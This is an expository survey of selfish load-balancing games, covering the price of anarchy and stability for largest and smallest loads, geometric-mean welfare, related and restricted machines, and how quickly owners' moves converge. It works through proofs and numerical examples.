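Chen and colleagues prove that the load ratio of a stable assignment is at most twice the best possible if every machine has a task. The bound follows easily when the busiest machine has at least two tasks. Every other machine then has at least half the largest load, so the load ratio is at most 2, and the best possible ratio is at least 1.

The argument fails when a machine holds only one huge task. Suppose five machines have loads of 10, 2, 1, 1 and 1, where the load of 10 is a single task and the load of 2 is two tasks of size 1. This assignment can be stable, yet its load ratio is 10. The proof therefore has to show that the best assignment also has a high ratio.

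Let H be the largest load and S the smallest, and let B be the highest load on any machine with at least two tasks. If there is no such machine, every task has a machine to itself and the assignment is optimal. Otherwise:

1. Every machine with a load above B has a single task. Suppose there are k such machines.
2. Every assignment must place the task of size H, so its largest load is at least H.
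3. In every assignment, at least m − k machines have none of these k large tasks. The remaining tasks add up to at most (m − k)B, so at least one of those machines has a load of at most B.
4. The best possible load ratio is therefore at least H/B. The stable assignment has a ratio of H/S, so it is worse by a factor of at most B/S.
5. The smallest task on the machine with load B is at most B/2. Its owner does not want to move to the least busy machine, so S is at least B/2, and B/S is at most 2.

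The bound on the smallest load improves this result when a huge task sits alone on the busiest machine. No assignment can then lower the largest load, so another assignment can improve the load ratio only by raising the smallest load, which gains a factor of at most 1.7. In the example with the task of size 10, the best assignment gives each of the other four machines a load of 1.25, which lowers the load ratio from 10 to 8, a factor of 1.25. A factor of 2 can arise only if several owners share the busiest machine.

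### One assignment under every measure

One family of instances, which Chen and colleagues take from Schuurman and Vredeveld, reaches both bounds exactly. Each instance has m machines, m(m − 1) tasks of size 1/m and two tasks of size 1. With four machines, there are twelve tasks of size 1/4 and two of size 1.

In one stable assignment, the two large tasks share a machine and each of the other machines has four small tasks. The loads are 2, 1, 1 and 1. The owner of a large task would still face a load of 2 after moving, and the small tasks are already on machines with the lowest load. In the best assignment, two machines have one large and one small task each, and the other two have five small tasks each, so every load is 1.25.

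The table also includes the *total cost*, which researchers use more often than the geometric mean. It is the sum, over all owners, of cost times task size, so on identical machines it equals the sum of the squared loads.

| Measure | Loads 2, 1, 1, 1 | Loads 1.25 everywhere | Factor lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest load | 2 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Smallest load | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Load ratio | 2 | 1 | 2 |
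| Nash social welfare | 1.32 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Total cost | 7 | 6.25 | 1.12 |

These factors are the instance's price of anarchy because it has no other stable loads. If the large tasks share a machine, stability requires a load of at least 1 on each of the other machines, and the twelve small tasks are just enough to provide it. If the large tasks are on different machines and the loads are unequal, some machine has a load of at least 1.5 and another has at most 1. The busier machine must have a small task, whose owner would move it to the other.

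The factor for the load ratio is the product of the factors for the largest and smallest loads, 1.6 × 1.25 = 2. This happens whenever the same assignment is best for both loads, as in example A. The worst-case factors, near 2 for the largest load and near 1.7 for the smallest, cannot occur together, so the worst case for the load ratio is not their product, 3.4. As the number of machines in this family grows, the factor for the largest load rises towards 2 while the factor for the smallest falls towards 1.

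As in example A, balancing the loads raises the average cost per owner when all owners count equally, here from 1.14 to 1.25. It lowers the cost for the two large owners but raises it by 0.25 for each of the twelve small ones.

### Assignments that minimise the squared loads

The price of anarchy is based on the worst stable assignment. Asadpour and Saberi proposed a less pessimistic measure, based on owners who usually choose their best machine but sometimes make mistakes. On identical machines, these owners tend to settle on an assignment with the lowest sum of squared loads. Mamageishvili and Penna study how large the largest load can be in such an assignment.

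Every selfish move lowers the sum of the squared loads. If the owner of a task of size p moves it from a machine with load L to one with load L′, the sum falls by 2p(L − L′ − p), which is positive exactly when the owner gains. An assignment that minimises the sum is therefore stable. In the four-machine instance, the sum is 7 for the unbalanced assignment and 6.25 for the balanced one, so owners who occasionally make mistakes would tend to end up with the balanced loads.

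Mamageishvili and Penna prove that an assignment with the lowest sum of squares has a largest load of at most 4/3 of the optimum, however many machines there are. They scale the loads so that the optimum is 1 and suppose that the busiest machine has a load of 1 + α, with α above 1/3. Every task on it must then be larger than α, because moving a smaller one to the least busy machine would lower the sum. By considering swaps of groups of tasks, they show that every other machine has either two tasks larger than α or one task too large to share a machine with a task larger than α in the optimum. These tasks cannot all fit on m machines without a load above 1, because any three tasks larger than 1/3 add up to more than 1.

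Example B shows that the largest load may still not be optimal. Loads of 19, 15 and 15 have a lower sum of squares than loads of 18, 18 and 13 (811 against 817), but their largest load is 19/18 of the optimum. The smallest instance of Mamageishvili and Penna is, after scaling, the same set of tasks with the 13 increased to 13.5. The two sums are then equal, and the largest load can be 19.5 instead of 18, a ratio of 13/12. In their larger instances the ratio approaches 7/6. They believe that 7/6 is the worst case, but the exact value, between 7/6 and 4/3, remains open.

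### Why logarithms do not turn the geometric mean into a sum

In the 2022 journal version of their paper, Bilò and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric mean can favour less equal costs, and they now justify it mainly by its response to relative changes.

In one example, an owner has a cost of at least 1,000 and nine others have costs of at least 10 each. One outcome gives the first owner a cost of 1,400 and the others 20 each. Another gives the first owner 1,500 and the others 10 each. The first outcome is better by both the largest and the average cost, although nine owners' costs are twice as high as necessary. The second is better by the geometric mean.

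Replacing every cost by its logarithm turns the product of costs into a sum, but the existing theory of total cost still doesn't bound the price of anarchy for the geometric mean. That theory bounds the ratio of two sums. The price of anarchy here is the ratio of two geometric means, and its logarithm is proportional to the difference between the two sums.

In the four-machine instance, the geometric means are 1.32 and 1.25, so the loss is a factor of 1.06. The ratio of their logarithms is 1.24. If we measure every task in units a tenth as large, both means become ten times as large and the loss stays at 1.06, but the ratio of the logarithms falls to 1.02. A bound on that ratio therefore depends on the choice of unit, and we can't infer anything definite about the loss from it.

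### The upper bound for the geometric mean

Bilò and colleagues allow an owner's cost to be any non-decreasing function f of the load on their machine, and f may differ between machines. For example, the delay on a network link may grow faster than its traffic. Their main results concern polynomials of degree at most p with no negative coefficients. For p = 1, these include costs proportional to the load, whatever the speed of each machine.

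For each machine, let k be its load in a stable assignment and o its load in an optimal one. Let W be the total size of the tasks.

1. No owner would gain by switching to the machine that they use in the optimal assignment. After the switch, the load there would be k plus the size of the owner's task. This task is part of the optimal load o, so the owner's current cost is at most f(k + o) for that machine.
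2. Raise each of these inequalities to the power of the owner's task size and multiply them all. The owners on a machine have tasks that add up to its load, so this gives

   **product of f(k)^k ≤ product of f(k + o)^o,**

   where each product runs over the machines.
3. Divide both sides by the product of f(o)^o and take the W-th root. The left side becomes the loss. The right side becomes a geometric mean of the ratios f(k + o)/f(o), in which each machine has weight o/W.
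4. For a polynomial of degree p, each ratio is at most ((k + o)/o)^p, or (1 + k/o)^p.
5. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights. The arithmetic mean of the terms 1 + k/o is the sum of (o + k)/W, which is at most 2 because the stable loads and the optimal loads each add up to W.

The loss is therefore at most

**2^p,**

which is 2 for linear costs and 4 for quadratic ones. For general cost functions, Bilò and colleagues first use a linear program to show that the worst case involves at most two kinds of machine. Polynomials allow the shorter route above.

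The proof requires only that each owner can use the machine that the optimal assignment gives their task. The bound therefore holds for machines of different speeds and for tasks that only some machines can run, and the number of machines does not matter.

The bound is the exact worst case even if all machines have the same cost function, provided that some owners cannot use some of them. Bilò and colleagues use an instance that, in simplified form, has one machine on level 1, two on level 2, four on level 3 and so on. In the stable assignment, each machine on level j has two tasks of size 1/2^j, which can run only on levels j and j + 1. A machine on the next level has half the load, so an owner who moved there would raise its load to that of the old machine and face the same cost. If all tasks moved to the next level together, each would have a machine to itself, and with linear costs every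 owner's cost would halve.

Because the chain is finite, the tasks on its last level stay where they are and share their machines with the tasks from the level above. Each level has the same total work, so these exceptions matter less as the chain grows. With linear costs, the loss is at least 1.62 for ten levels and 1.96 for a hundred.

Bilò and colleagues show that the factor can also approach 2^p when every owner can use every machine but the machines have different cost functions.

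### Identical machines open to every owner

These bad instances occur only when some machines are closed to some tasks or the machines differ. If all machines have the same speed and are open to every task, the loss is far smaller because stable loads cannot differ much.

Scale the loads so that the smallest is 1. A machine with at least two tasks then has a load of at most 2. Suppose for now that no machine has a load above 2. Since L ln L curves upwards, the geometric mean for a given average load is highest when every load is either 1 or 2. If a fraction x of the machines has load 2, the average load is 1 + x and the geometric mean is 4^(x/(1 + x)). The optimal geometric mean cannot be below the average load, so the loss is at most

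**4^(x/(1 + x)) / (1 + x).**

This is largest when x is about 0.386, where it equals 2/(e ln 2), or about 1.0615. A machine with a load above 2 has a single large task that every assignment must place somewhere. These machines add the same amount to both sides of the comparison, so they only reduce the relative loss.

Instances can come arbitrarily close to this value. In these instances, about 38.6 per cent of the machines each hold two tasks of size 1, and very small tasks fill the others to a load of 1. Placing the large tasks on separate machines would allow the small ones to even out the loads. The longest-first algorithm returns a stable assignment, so on identical machines it too is at most about 6.2 per cent worse than the optimum by this measure.

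The same reasoning gives an exact worst case of 9/8 for the total cost. The family of instances above already reaches it with three machines, where the loads are 2, 1 and 1 instead of 4/3 each, and the sums of squares are 6 and 16/3. *The Impact of Selfish Behavior in Load Balancing Games* (Bilò and Vinci, 2022) extends this result to a wide range of cost functions. Its formula again combines machines with load x and machines with load x/2. For costs that grow with the square of the load, it gives a factor of 343/243, or about 1.41.

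Bilò and Vinci also cover owners who move only if their current cost is more than 1 + ε times what it would be elsewhere. Raising ε from 0 to 0.1 means a shared machine can have about 2.44 times the smallest load, up from 2 times. For linear costs, the worst loss in total cost rises from 12.5 to about 21 per cent.

### Very small tasks and tasks that arrive one by one

When tasks are infinitely small, no owner's move changes any load noticeably. Bilò and colleagues prove that the loss in the geometric mean is then at most e^(p/e), or about 1.44^p. For linear costs, two machines are enough to reach this bound. The cost on the first machine equals its load, and the cost on the second is always e, about 2.72. If there are e units of work, all on the first machine, everyone pays e and nobody gains by moving. Keeping one unit there and moving the rest would lower the cost of that unit to 1 without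 raising anyone else's.

This loss comes from the machine with a fixed cost. If each machine's cost is proportional to its load and all machines are open, there is no loss by this measure when tasks are infinitely small. All owners then have the same cost in a stable assignment, and shifting work can only raise the geometric mean.

Bilò and colleagues also consider a planner who must place each task as it arrives, without knowing what comes next, and can never move it. A greedy planner puts each task on the machine that keeps the geometric mean of the costs so far as low as possible. The result can be up to 4^p times worse than the optimum, and no other method under these conditions can guarantee a better factor for polynomial costs. For linear costs, the worst-case factor is 4, compared with 2 when selfish owners can keep moving their tasks until nobody gains by moving.

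The greedy method also gives a fast approximation when all the tasks are known in advance. Bilò and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm can do better than 4^p in their general model.

### Comparison with the total cost

The table compares worst-case losses in the geometric mean and in the total cost. Both measures scale with the owners' costs, so the factors are comparable. The figures for identical machines assume costs proportional to the load or to its square. The other rows allow closed machines and any polynomial cost of the given degree.

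| Setting | Geometric mean, linear | Total cost, linear | Geometric mean, quadratic | Total cost, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical machines open to all | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| Selfish owners, any task sizes | 2 | 2.62 | 4 | 9.91 |
| Selfish owners, equal task sizes | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 9.58 |
| Infinitely small tasks | 1.44 | 1.33 | 2.09 | 1.63 |
| Greedy placement on arrival | 4 | 5.83 | 16 | 56.9 |

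The geometric mean gives the smaller factor except when tasks are infinitely small. The gap widens as costs become steeper, because a few very high costs can dominate a sum but have less effect on a product. The stable assignments are the same under both measures, so a smaller factor does not mean that the owners are better off.

Restrictions on which machines owners can use also affect the total cost. Bilò and Vinci report that for identical machines with linear costs, the worst loss in total cost rises from 9/8 to at least 5/2 when some machines are closed to some owners. If all tasks also have the same size, the worst loss with closed machines is about 2.01.

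The two measures differ most when owners need several resources at once, such as all the links along a route through a network. For linear costs, this does not change the worst loss in total cost, but Bilò and colleagues show that it raises the worst loss in the geometric mean from 2 to n, the number of owners. A designer can therefore rely on the factor of 2 only if each task uses a single machine.

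## Machines of different speeds and tasks limited to some machines

The factors of 1.7 for the smallest load and 2 for the largest hold only when all machines have the same speed and accept every task. Suppose one machine has speed 1, another has speed 3, and there are two tasks of size 3. If each machine gets one task, the loads are 3 and 1. The owner on the slow machine would then move to the fast one, where the load would be 2, and neither owner would gain by moving back. Every stable assignment therefore leaves the slow machine idle, so the smallest load is 0 instead of 1, even if a designer may propose the assignment.

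### The threshold at a speed ratio of 2

*The cost of selfishness for maximizing the minimum load* (Epstein, Kleiman and van Stee, 2014) shows that the outcome depends on s, the ratio of the fastest machine speed to the slowest.

| Speed ratio s | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | at most 2 | finite, of order 1/(2 − s) |
| Exactly 2 | at most 2 | infinite |
| Above 2 | infinite | infinite |

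For ratios above 2, take m machines whose slowest speed is 1 and whose fastest is s, and m tasks of size s.

1. The smallest load is above zero only if every machine has exactly one task. The fastest machine then has a load of 1 and no machine has less, so the best smallest load is 1.
2. The owner on the slowest machine has a load of s. On the fastest machine, they would share with one other task and face a load of 2s/s = 2.
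3. Since 2 is less than s, this owner moves. Every stable assignment therefore leaves a machine idle.

At a ratio of exactly 2, the owner in step 3 would gain nothing, so one task per machine is stable. Leaving the slowest machine idle and putting two tasks on the fastest is also stable, because each owner there has a load of 2 and would still have a load of 2 after moving to the idle machine.

If the fastest machine is less than twice as fast as the slowest and there are at least as many tasks as machines, no machine is idle at equilibrium. *Price of Anarchy for Maximizing the Minimum Machine Load* (Chirkova, 2017) gives a short proof. If one machine is idle, another has at least two tasks, and the smallest of them is at most half of that machine's work. The idle machine is more than half as fast as the other, so the owner of this task would gain by moving it there.

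A machine can still be almost idle. If we add one task of size 2 − s to the m tasks of size s, the slowest machine can hold only this small task while two large ones share the fastest. An owner who moved from the fastest machine to the slowest would still face a load of (2 − s) + s = 2. The smallest load is 2 − s, but putting one large task on each machine would raise it to at least 1, so the loss is at least 1/(2 − s).

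The upper bound on the loss comes from scaling the task sizes so that the smallest load in the best assignment is 1 and counting every task larger than 1 as if its size were 1.

1. In the best assignment, every machine has a count of at least 1, so the total count is at least m.
2. If the least busy machine in the stable assignment has a count of at least 1, its load is at least 1/s. Otherwise some other machine has a count above 1. It must have at least two tasks, and their total size q is more than 1.
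3. The smallest of these tasks has a size of at most q/2, so moving it to the least busy machine would add at most q/2 to the load there. The owner stays, although their current load is at least q/s. The smallest load is therefore at least q/s − q/2, which is more than 1/s − 1/2.

The loss is thus at most 2s/(2 − s), however many machines there are. For a speed ratio of 1.5, this is 6.

The bound on the price of stability comes from the longest-first algorithm. When speeds differ, the algorithm puts each task on the machine whose load would be lowest afterwards, and the result is still stable. If s is at most 2 and ties go to the slower machine, the m largest tasks end up on separate machines, because sharing with a task at least as large is never quicker than using an idle machine. Epstein and colleagues prove that the smallest load is at least half the best possible. They take a supposed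 counterexample with almost the least possible total work and show that one of its large tasks could be smaller without changing the smallest load in either the algorithm's assignment or the best one, which contradicts the choice of counterexample.

### Exact losses for two machines

For two machines with speeds 1 and s, Epstein and colleagues find that the price of anarchy for the smallest load is exactly

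**(s + 2)/((s + 1)(2 − s)) for s up to √2, and 2/(s(2 − s)) for s from √2 to 2.**

At s = 1.5, the second formula gives 2/0.75, or about 2.67. Tasks of sizes 3, 3 and 1 reach this value. If both 3s are on the fast machine, its load is 4 and the slow machine's load is 1. Neither owner of a 3 would gain by moving, because the slow machine's load would rise to 4, too. With one 3 on each machine and the 1 on the fast one, the slow machine's load is 3 and the fast machine's is 8/3, so the smallest load is 8/3 instead of 1.

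The first formula has a simple proof when the slow machine is the less busy one and the fast machine has at least two tasks. Let x be the load of the slow machine and y the total size of the tasks on the fast one. The smallest task on the fast machine has size at most y/2, and its owner would not gain by moving it to the slow machine, so x + y/2 is at least y/s. This gives y ≤ 2sx/(2 − s). If the best smallest load is 1, the total size x + y is at least 1 + s. Together, these inequalities give x ≥ (1 + s)(2 − s)/(2 + s), which is the reciprocal of the formula. The same bound holds in the remaining cases.

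Four tasks reach this bound when s is below √2. With s = 1.25, their sizes are 45, 45, 20 and 7. In the stable assignment, the two tasks of size 45 share the fast machine, which has a load of 72, and the slow machine has a load of 27. In the best assignment, the slow machine has a 45 and the 7, the fast one has a 45 and the 20, and both loads are 52. The loss is 52/27, or about 1.93. In general, the sizes are proportional to s(s + 1), s(s + 1), s and 2 − s². The last size reaches zero at s = √2, beyond which this pattern can't balance the loads perfectly and the second formula applies.

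The table compares these losses with those for the largest load on two machines, which *The price of anarchy on uniformly related machines revisited* (Epstein and van Stee, 2009) quotes from earlier work. The loss for the largest load is 1 + s/(s + 2) for s up to √2, s for s from √2 to about 1.618, and 1 + 1/s for larger s.

| Speed ratio | Largest load, price of anarchy | Smallest load, price of anarchy | Smallest load, price of stability at most |
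|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.93 | 1.07 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.75 | 1.57 | 4.57 | 1.43 |
| 1.9 | 1.53 | 10.5 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 1.5 | infinite | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.33 | infinite | infinite |

A very fast machine makes the largest load easier to control because, in the extreme case, it can do nearly all the work by itself. For the same reason, the slow machine may get no work.

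The last column jumps when the speed ratio passes 2. At a ratio of 2, a designer who proposes the best stable assignment loses at most a factor of 1.5, but just above 2 there may be no stable assignment that uses both machines. Tan, Wan and colleagues (2012) determined the exact price of stability for two machines at every speed ratio in *Inefficiency of equilibria for the machine covering game on uniform machines*.

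The price of stability can exceed 1, for example with tasks of sizes 30, 11 and 10 on machines of speeds 1 and 2. The best assignment puts the 30 on the fast machine and the other two on the slow one, for loads of 15 and 21. The owner of the 10 then moves to the fast machine, because the load there would be 20 rather than 21. This leaves the slow machine with a load of 11, and no stable assignment has a higher minimum load. The price of stability in this example is therefore 15/11, and it approaches 1.5 as the size of the middle task falls towards 10.

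This move lowers the smallest load because the task adds only 5 to the fast machine's load but removes 10 from the slow one's. Such a move could never lower the smallest load on identical machines.

### A third machine can make the guarantee worse

Chirkova solves the case of three machines with speeds 1, r and s, where r lies between 1 and s, and s is below 2. The price of anarchy for the smallest load is

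**(2 + s)/((1 + r)(2 − s)) if rs is at most 2, and 2/(r(2 − s)) otherwise.**

If r equals s, these formulas are the same as those for two machines, so adding a second fast machine changes nothing, while adding a second slow machine increases the loss. With s = 1.5, the price of anarchy is 2.67 for r = 1.5, 3.11 for r = 1.25 and 3.5 for r = 1.

Tasks of sizes 21, 12, 12, 2 and 2 on machines of speeds 1, 1 and 1.5 reach the value of 3.5. In one stable assignment, the two 12s are on the fast machine, the 21 is alone on a slow machine, and the 2s are on the other slow machine. The loads are 16, 21 and 4. The owner of the 21 has no reason to move to the fast machine, because joining the two 12s there would mean a load of 30. In the best assignment, the 21 is on the fast machine and each slow machine has a 12 and a 2, so every load is 14, which is 3.5 times the smallest load in the stable assignment.

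Chirkova proves that adding a third machine to two never lowers the price of anarchy if all speed ratios are below 2. Chirkova likens this to the Braess paradox, in which extra capacity makes a network perform worse. The result concerns worst-case ratios, so a particular set of tasks need not fare worse with an extra machine. For more than three machines, the formula gives a lower bound if r is the second-slowest speed and s is the fastest. In Chirkova's computations for four machines, this bound was exact except when all the speeds were close together.

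### Closed machines and the smallest load

Restrictions can do similar harm even when all machines have the same speed. The mildest kind is a hierarchy, in which one machine accepts every task and the other accepts only some. Chirkova quotes a result by Wu, Cheng and Ji for two such machines, where the slower machine has speed 1 and accepts every task, and the faster has speed s. The price of anarchy for the smallest load is (1 + s)/s up to a speed ratio of about 1.21. Above that ratio, the formulas for two machines without a hierarchy apply.

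When the machines have equal speeds, the hierarchy raises the loss from 1.5 to 2. Suppose two machines share one task of size 2 and two of size 1, and one of the size-1 tasks must run on the first machine. If the size-2 task is also on the first machine and the other size-1 task is on the second, the loads are 3 and 1. The owner of the size-2 task would still face a load of 3 after moving, and the owner of the restricted task would gain by moving but isn't allowed to. Putting both size-1 tasks on the first machine and the size-2 task on the second would give loads of 2 and 2.

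With three machines and general restrictions, the price of anarchy can be infinite. Suppose machines A, B and C have equal speeds and there are three tasks of size 1. Two of the tasks can run only on A or B, and the third only on B or C. If the first two are on A and the third is on B, the loads are 2, 1 and 0. This assignment is stable because an owner on A would still face a load of 2 after moving to B, and the owner on B would still face a load of 1 after moving to C. The best assignment gives every machine one task, so its smallest load is 1 instead of 0.

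The lexicographic argument still gives a price of stability of 1, so a designer who proposes an assignment can avoid the loss here. Avoiding the loss may be impossible when speeds differ by more than a factor of 2.

### Why the largest load grows only slowly

The loss, measured by the largest load, stays finite when either machines differ in speed or tasks are limited to some machines, but its worst case for m machines grows in proportion to log m / log log m.

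Gairing, Lücking and colleagues (2006), in *The Price of Anarchy for Restricted Parallel Links*, prove this for restricted machines of equal speed. Their instance extends the one with machines A, B and C. It arranges the machines in layers, and each task of size 1 can run on its own layer or the next. The version with a largest load of 3 has eleven machines and eleven tasks:

| Layer | Machines | Tasks on each, stable | Tasks on each, best |
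|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Each layer has a load one lower than the layer before, so an owner who moved down one layer would face the same load as before. The best assignment keeps one task in layer 0 and moves all the others down one layer, which reduces the largest load from 3 to 1.

In this construction, a loss of 4 takes 49 machines, a loss of 5 takes 261 and a loss of 9 takes 876,809. The number of machines, m, grows roughly like the factorial of the loss, so the loss grows roughly like the inverse of the factorial function, which gives log m / log log m.

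No stable assignment can avoid this growth. Suppose a machine has a load of p units, where one unit is the largest load in the best assignment. The best assignment must place at least p − 1 of those units on other machines, and since each takes at most one unit, the tasks can run on at least p − 1 other machines. In the stable assignment, these machines must have loads of at least p − 1, or some owner would move to them. They are overloaded too, so there must be still more machines with loads of at least p − 2, and so on. For a million machines of equal speed, the loss is below 11.5 by the bound of Gairing and colleagues. They also report that the same order of growth is possible when every task can use only two machines.

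On machines of different speeds that are open to all, the speeds have to keep the owners in place. Fiat, Kaplan and colleagues (2007), in *Strong price of anarchy for machine load balancing*, describe the instance by Czumaj and Vöcking that shows this. With five groups of machines, it looks as follows:

| Machines in the group | Speed | Tasks on each machine | Size of each task | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
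| 1 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 24 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 24 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |

The faster machines are busier. A task from one group would take a time of 2 on a machine in the next group, 4 in the group after that, and so on. These times are always more than the difference in load, so no owner wants to move their task. If every group's tasks moved to the next group together, each task would have a machine to itself and the largest load would be 2 instead of 4.

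Fiat and colleagues point out that owners who can act jointly would leave this assignment. If no group of owners can all gain by moving together, the worst loss falls to the order of log m / (log log m)², which still grows with m, the number of machines.

The instance needs many different speeds as well as many machines. Milosavljevic (2004) explains Czumaj and Vöcking's upper bound in *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy in the KP Model*. Suppose we sort the machines from fastest to slowest and mark where the load first falls below each multiple of the smallest achievable maximum load. The speed must fall by at least half between any mark and the second mark after it. The loss is therefore also at most on the order of the logarithm of the ratio between the fastest and slowest speeds.

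Epstein and van Stee show that with p different speeds, where p is at least 2, the price of anarchy for the largest load, taken over all numbers of machines, is exactly p + 1. In a computing centre with two generations of servers, the largest load at equilibrium is therefore at most 3 times the smallest possible, even if the centre has thousands of servers.

One fast machine among many slow ones is enough to approach this factor of 3. Suppose the fast machine has speed 3 and six tasks of size 1, so its load is 2. A task of size 3 is alone on a slow machine of speed 1, and very small tasks fill the other slow machines to a load of 1. The owner of the large task would still have a load of 3 after moving to the fast machine, and no other owner would gain by moving. The best assignment puts the large task on the fast machine and spreads out the rest. Its largest load approaches 1 as the number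 of slow machines grows.

Combining different speeds with restrictions makes the price of anarchy much higher. Gairing and colleagues prove that for m machines it is then at least m − 1 and less than m. In their example with four machines of speeds 6, 6, 3 and 1, there are three tasks of sizes 6, 6 and 3. The first task can use machine 1 or 2, the second machine 2 or 3, and the third machine 3 or 4. If each task is on the higher-numbered of its two machines, the loads are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and no owner gains by moving alone to the other machine. If all three moved, every task would finish at time 1. Equal task sizes limit the price of anarchy. For 100 equal tasks, the bound of Gairing and colleagues is below 7, however many machines there are.

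By contrast, the bound of 2 that Bilò and colleagues give for the geometric mean with linear costs still holds here.

### Unrelated machines

If each task can have an arbitrary running time on each machine, there is no guarantee on the largest load, even with only two tasks. *Selfish Jobs with Favorite Machines* (Chen, Penna and Xu, 2018) gives an example in which two tasks have different favourite machines, and each takes time 1 on its favourite and s on the other. If each task is on the wrong machine, both loads are s. An owner who moved alone would face a load of s + 1, so both stay. Swapping the tasks would cut both loads to 1. The largest load is therefore s times what it could be, and s can be arbitrarily large.

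The price of stability for the largest load is still 1, so this loss comes entirely from a failure to coordinate. If groups of owners could move together whenever every member gains, the two owners would swap machines. The worst loss for m unrelated machines would then be exactly m.

Chen, Penna and Xu also study two machines where each task runs faster on one machine and takes s times as long on the other. The price of anarchy is then s + 1/(s² + s + 1), only slightly above the loss in the example. If this model fits, a designer who knows that no task takes more than, say, 20 per cent longer on its slower machine has a useful bound. Cohen and colleagues report that changing the order in which machines run their tasks can also limit the loss on unrelated machines to the order of m.

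### What to check before relying on a guarantee

The speed ratio is the first thing to check if the aim is to keep the smallest load high. A ratio just below 2 offers little protection, since with two machines at a ratio of 1.9, the smallest load can fall to about a tenth of the optimum. The ratio depends only on the fastest and slowest machines, so one slow old server can remove the guarantee for a whole group.

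As on identical machines, the loss is limited when tasks are small. If every machine accepts every task and owners choose freely, the smallest load falls short of the best possible by at most the time the largest task would take on the slowest machine. If this time is a tenth of the best smallest load, owners achieve at least 90 per cent of the best, even with speeds of 1 and 100. In the opening example, the time is 3 and the best smallest load is 1, so the bound gives no guarantee.

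When tasks are restricted to some machines, the designer must also consider which tasks connect which machines. Suppose the machines have equal speeds and are listed in order of load. If the loads of two neighbours differ by more than the largest task, no task above this gap can run on a machine below it, because its owner would already have moved it. The machines below the gap have all the work they can get, so no assignment can raise the smallest load above the highest load among them. With m machines, the smallest load therefore falls short of the best possible by at most m − 1 times the size of the largest task. This bound is useful for a few machines with many small tasks, but not for long chains of machines with large tasks.

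An idle machine needs a separate check. For each task that may use it, the designer can compare the running time there with the owner's current load. If no owner would gain, the machine will stay idle until the tasks or the rules change. Whether this is a problem depends on whom the designer wants to treat fairly, as the opening example shows:

| Measure | One task on each machine | Both tasks on the fast machine |
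|---|---|---|
| Smallest load | 1 | 0 |
| Largest load | 3 | 2 |
| Average cost | 2 | 2 |
| Nash social welfare | 1.73 | 2 |
| Equal owners pay the same | No | Yes |

Chirkova justifies the smallest load with an example in which owners pay an amount equal to their delay. In a fair system, no owner should then pay far less than others thanks to a lucky choice, and no machine should earn little or nothing. These two demands conflict here, because one owner pays three times as much as the other for an equal task if both machines earn something, and the slow machine earns nothing if the owners pay the same.

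Sharing the fast machine is arguably fairer to the owners, and a designer who wants to protect them should look at the largest load instead of the smallest. When machines differ in speed, the smallest load measures time rather than work, which is a drawback if it is meant as a guarantee to the machines' operators. In the opening example, putting one task on each machine gives both operators equal work, although the loads are 3 and 1. If operators are paid by the amount of work they do, the designer should set a minimum for that amount.

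On unrelated machines, maximising the smallest load can lead to a wasteful assignment. In the example with two favourite machines, the smallest load is 1 when both tasks run on their fast machines and s when both run on their slow ones, so a designer who maximised it would choose the assignment that is worse for both owners.

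## The order, timing and randomness of owners' choices

The price of anarchy matters only if owners reach a stable assignment. They always do if they move one at a time. If they all react to the same loads at once, they may never settle. If they choose at random without seeing the loads, some machine will probably stay idle. A designer can often influence how owners choose, for instance by deciding who chooses first or who may move next.

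### Why moves made one at a time must end

The proof that stable assignments exist showed that every move that benefits its owner makes the sorted list of loads lexicographically smaller. No assignment can therefore occur twice, so the moves must eventually end at a stable assignment.

Even-Dar, Kesselman and Mansour (2007), in *Convergence Time to Nash Equilibrium in Load Balancing*, use this argument for unrelated machines, including those closed to some tasks. For machines of different speeds, they also measure the progress of each move with a sum. Each machine contributes the square of the total size of its tasks, divided by its speed, and each task contributes the square of its size, divided by the speed of its machine. If the owner of a task of size p moves it and cuts their cost by d, the sum falls by exactly 2pd. When sizes and speeds are whole numbers, d cannot be arbitrarily small,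 and the number of moves is at most of the order of W²s², where W is the total size of the tasks and s is the highest speed.

The argument assumes that owners know the current loads and stay where they are in a tie. *The Fixed Server Locality Gap of Count Load Assignment Games* (2026) states the same conditions for a related game between clients and servers, and adds a stopping rule under which the assignment is stable once a complete check of all clients finds none who would gain by moving. The proof does not cover clients who move simultaneously or rely on outdated loads.

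### Who moves first

On identical machines, the number of moves depends heavily on which owner moves next. The table gives Even-Dar and colleagues' results for n tasks on m machines when each owner who moves picks the best machine for their own task.

| Who moves next, among owners who would gain | Number of moves |
|---|---|
| The owner of the largest task | at most n |
| The owner who has wanted to move for longest | at most n(n + 1)/2 |
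| An owner picked at random | at most n(n + 1)/2 on average |
| The owner of the smallest task | at least (n/K)^K/(2·K!) in the worst case, with K = m − 1 |
| Anyone, if all sizes are whole numbers with total W | at most W + n |

Letting owners of the largest tasks move first amounts to the single repair pass described earlier, in which each owner moves at most once. If owners of the smallest tasks move first, each large task that moves can cause many small ones to move back.

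If tasks of sizes 9, 9, 3, 3, 1 and 1 all start on the first of two machines, smallest-first takes nine moves to balance the loads. Both 1s, both 3s and one 9 move to the second machine, making the loads 9 and 17. Both 1s and a 3 then return, making the loads 14 and 12, and a 1 moves across again, making them 13 and 13. Largest-first reaches the same loads in three moves, by moving one task of each size. If the pattern continues to n tasks, with two of each size and each size three times the previous one, smallest-first takes n²/4 moves and largest-first takes n/2.

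The difference is far greater with more machines. With 11 machines and 1,000 tasks, smallest-first can take more than 13 trillion moves, while largest-first never takes more than 1,000. Such long sequences require task sizes that differ enormously. If the sizes are whole numbers from 1 to 10, 1,000 tasks take at most 11,000 moves in any order, by the bound in the last row of the table.

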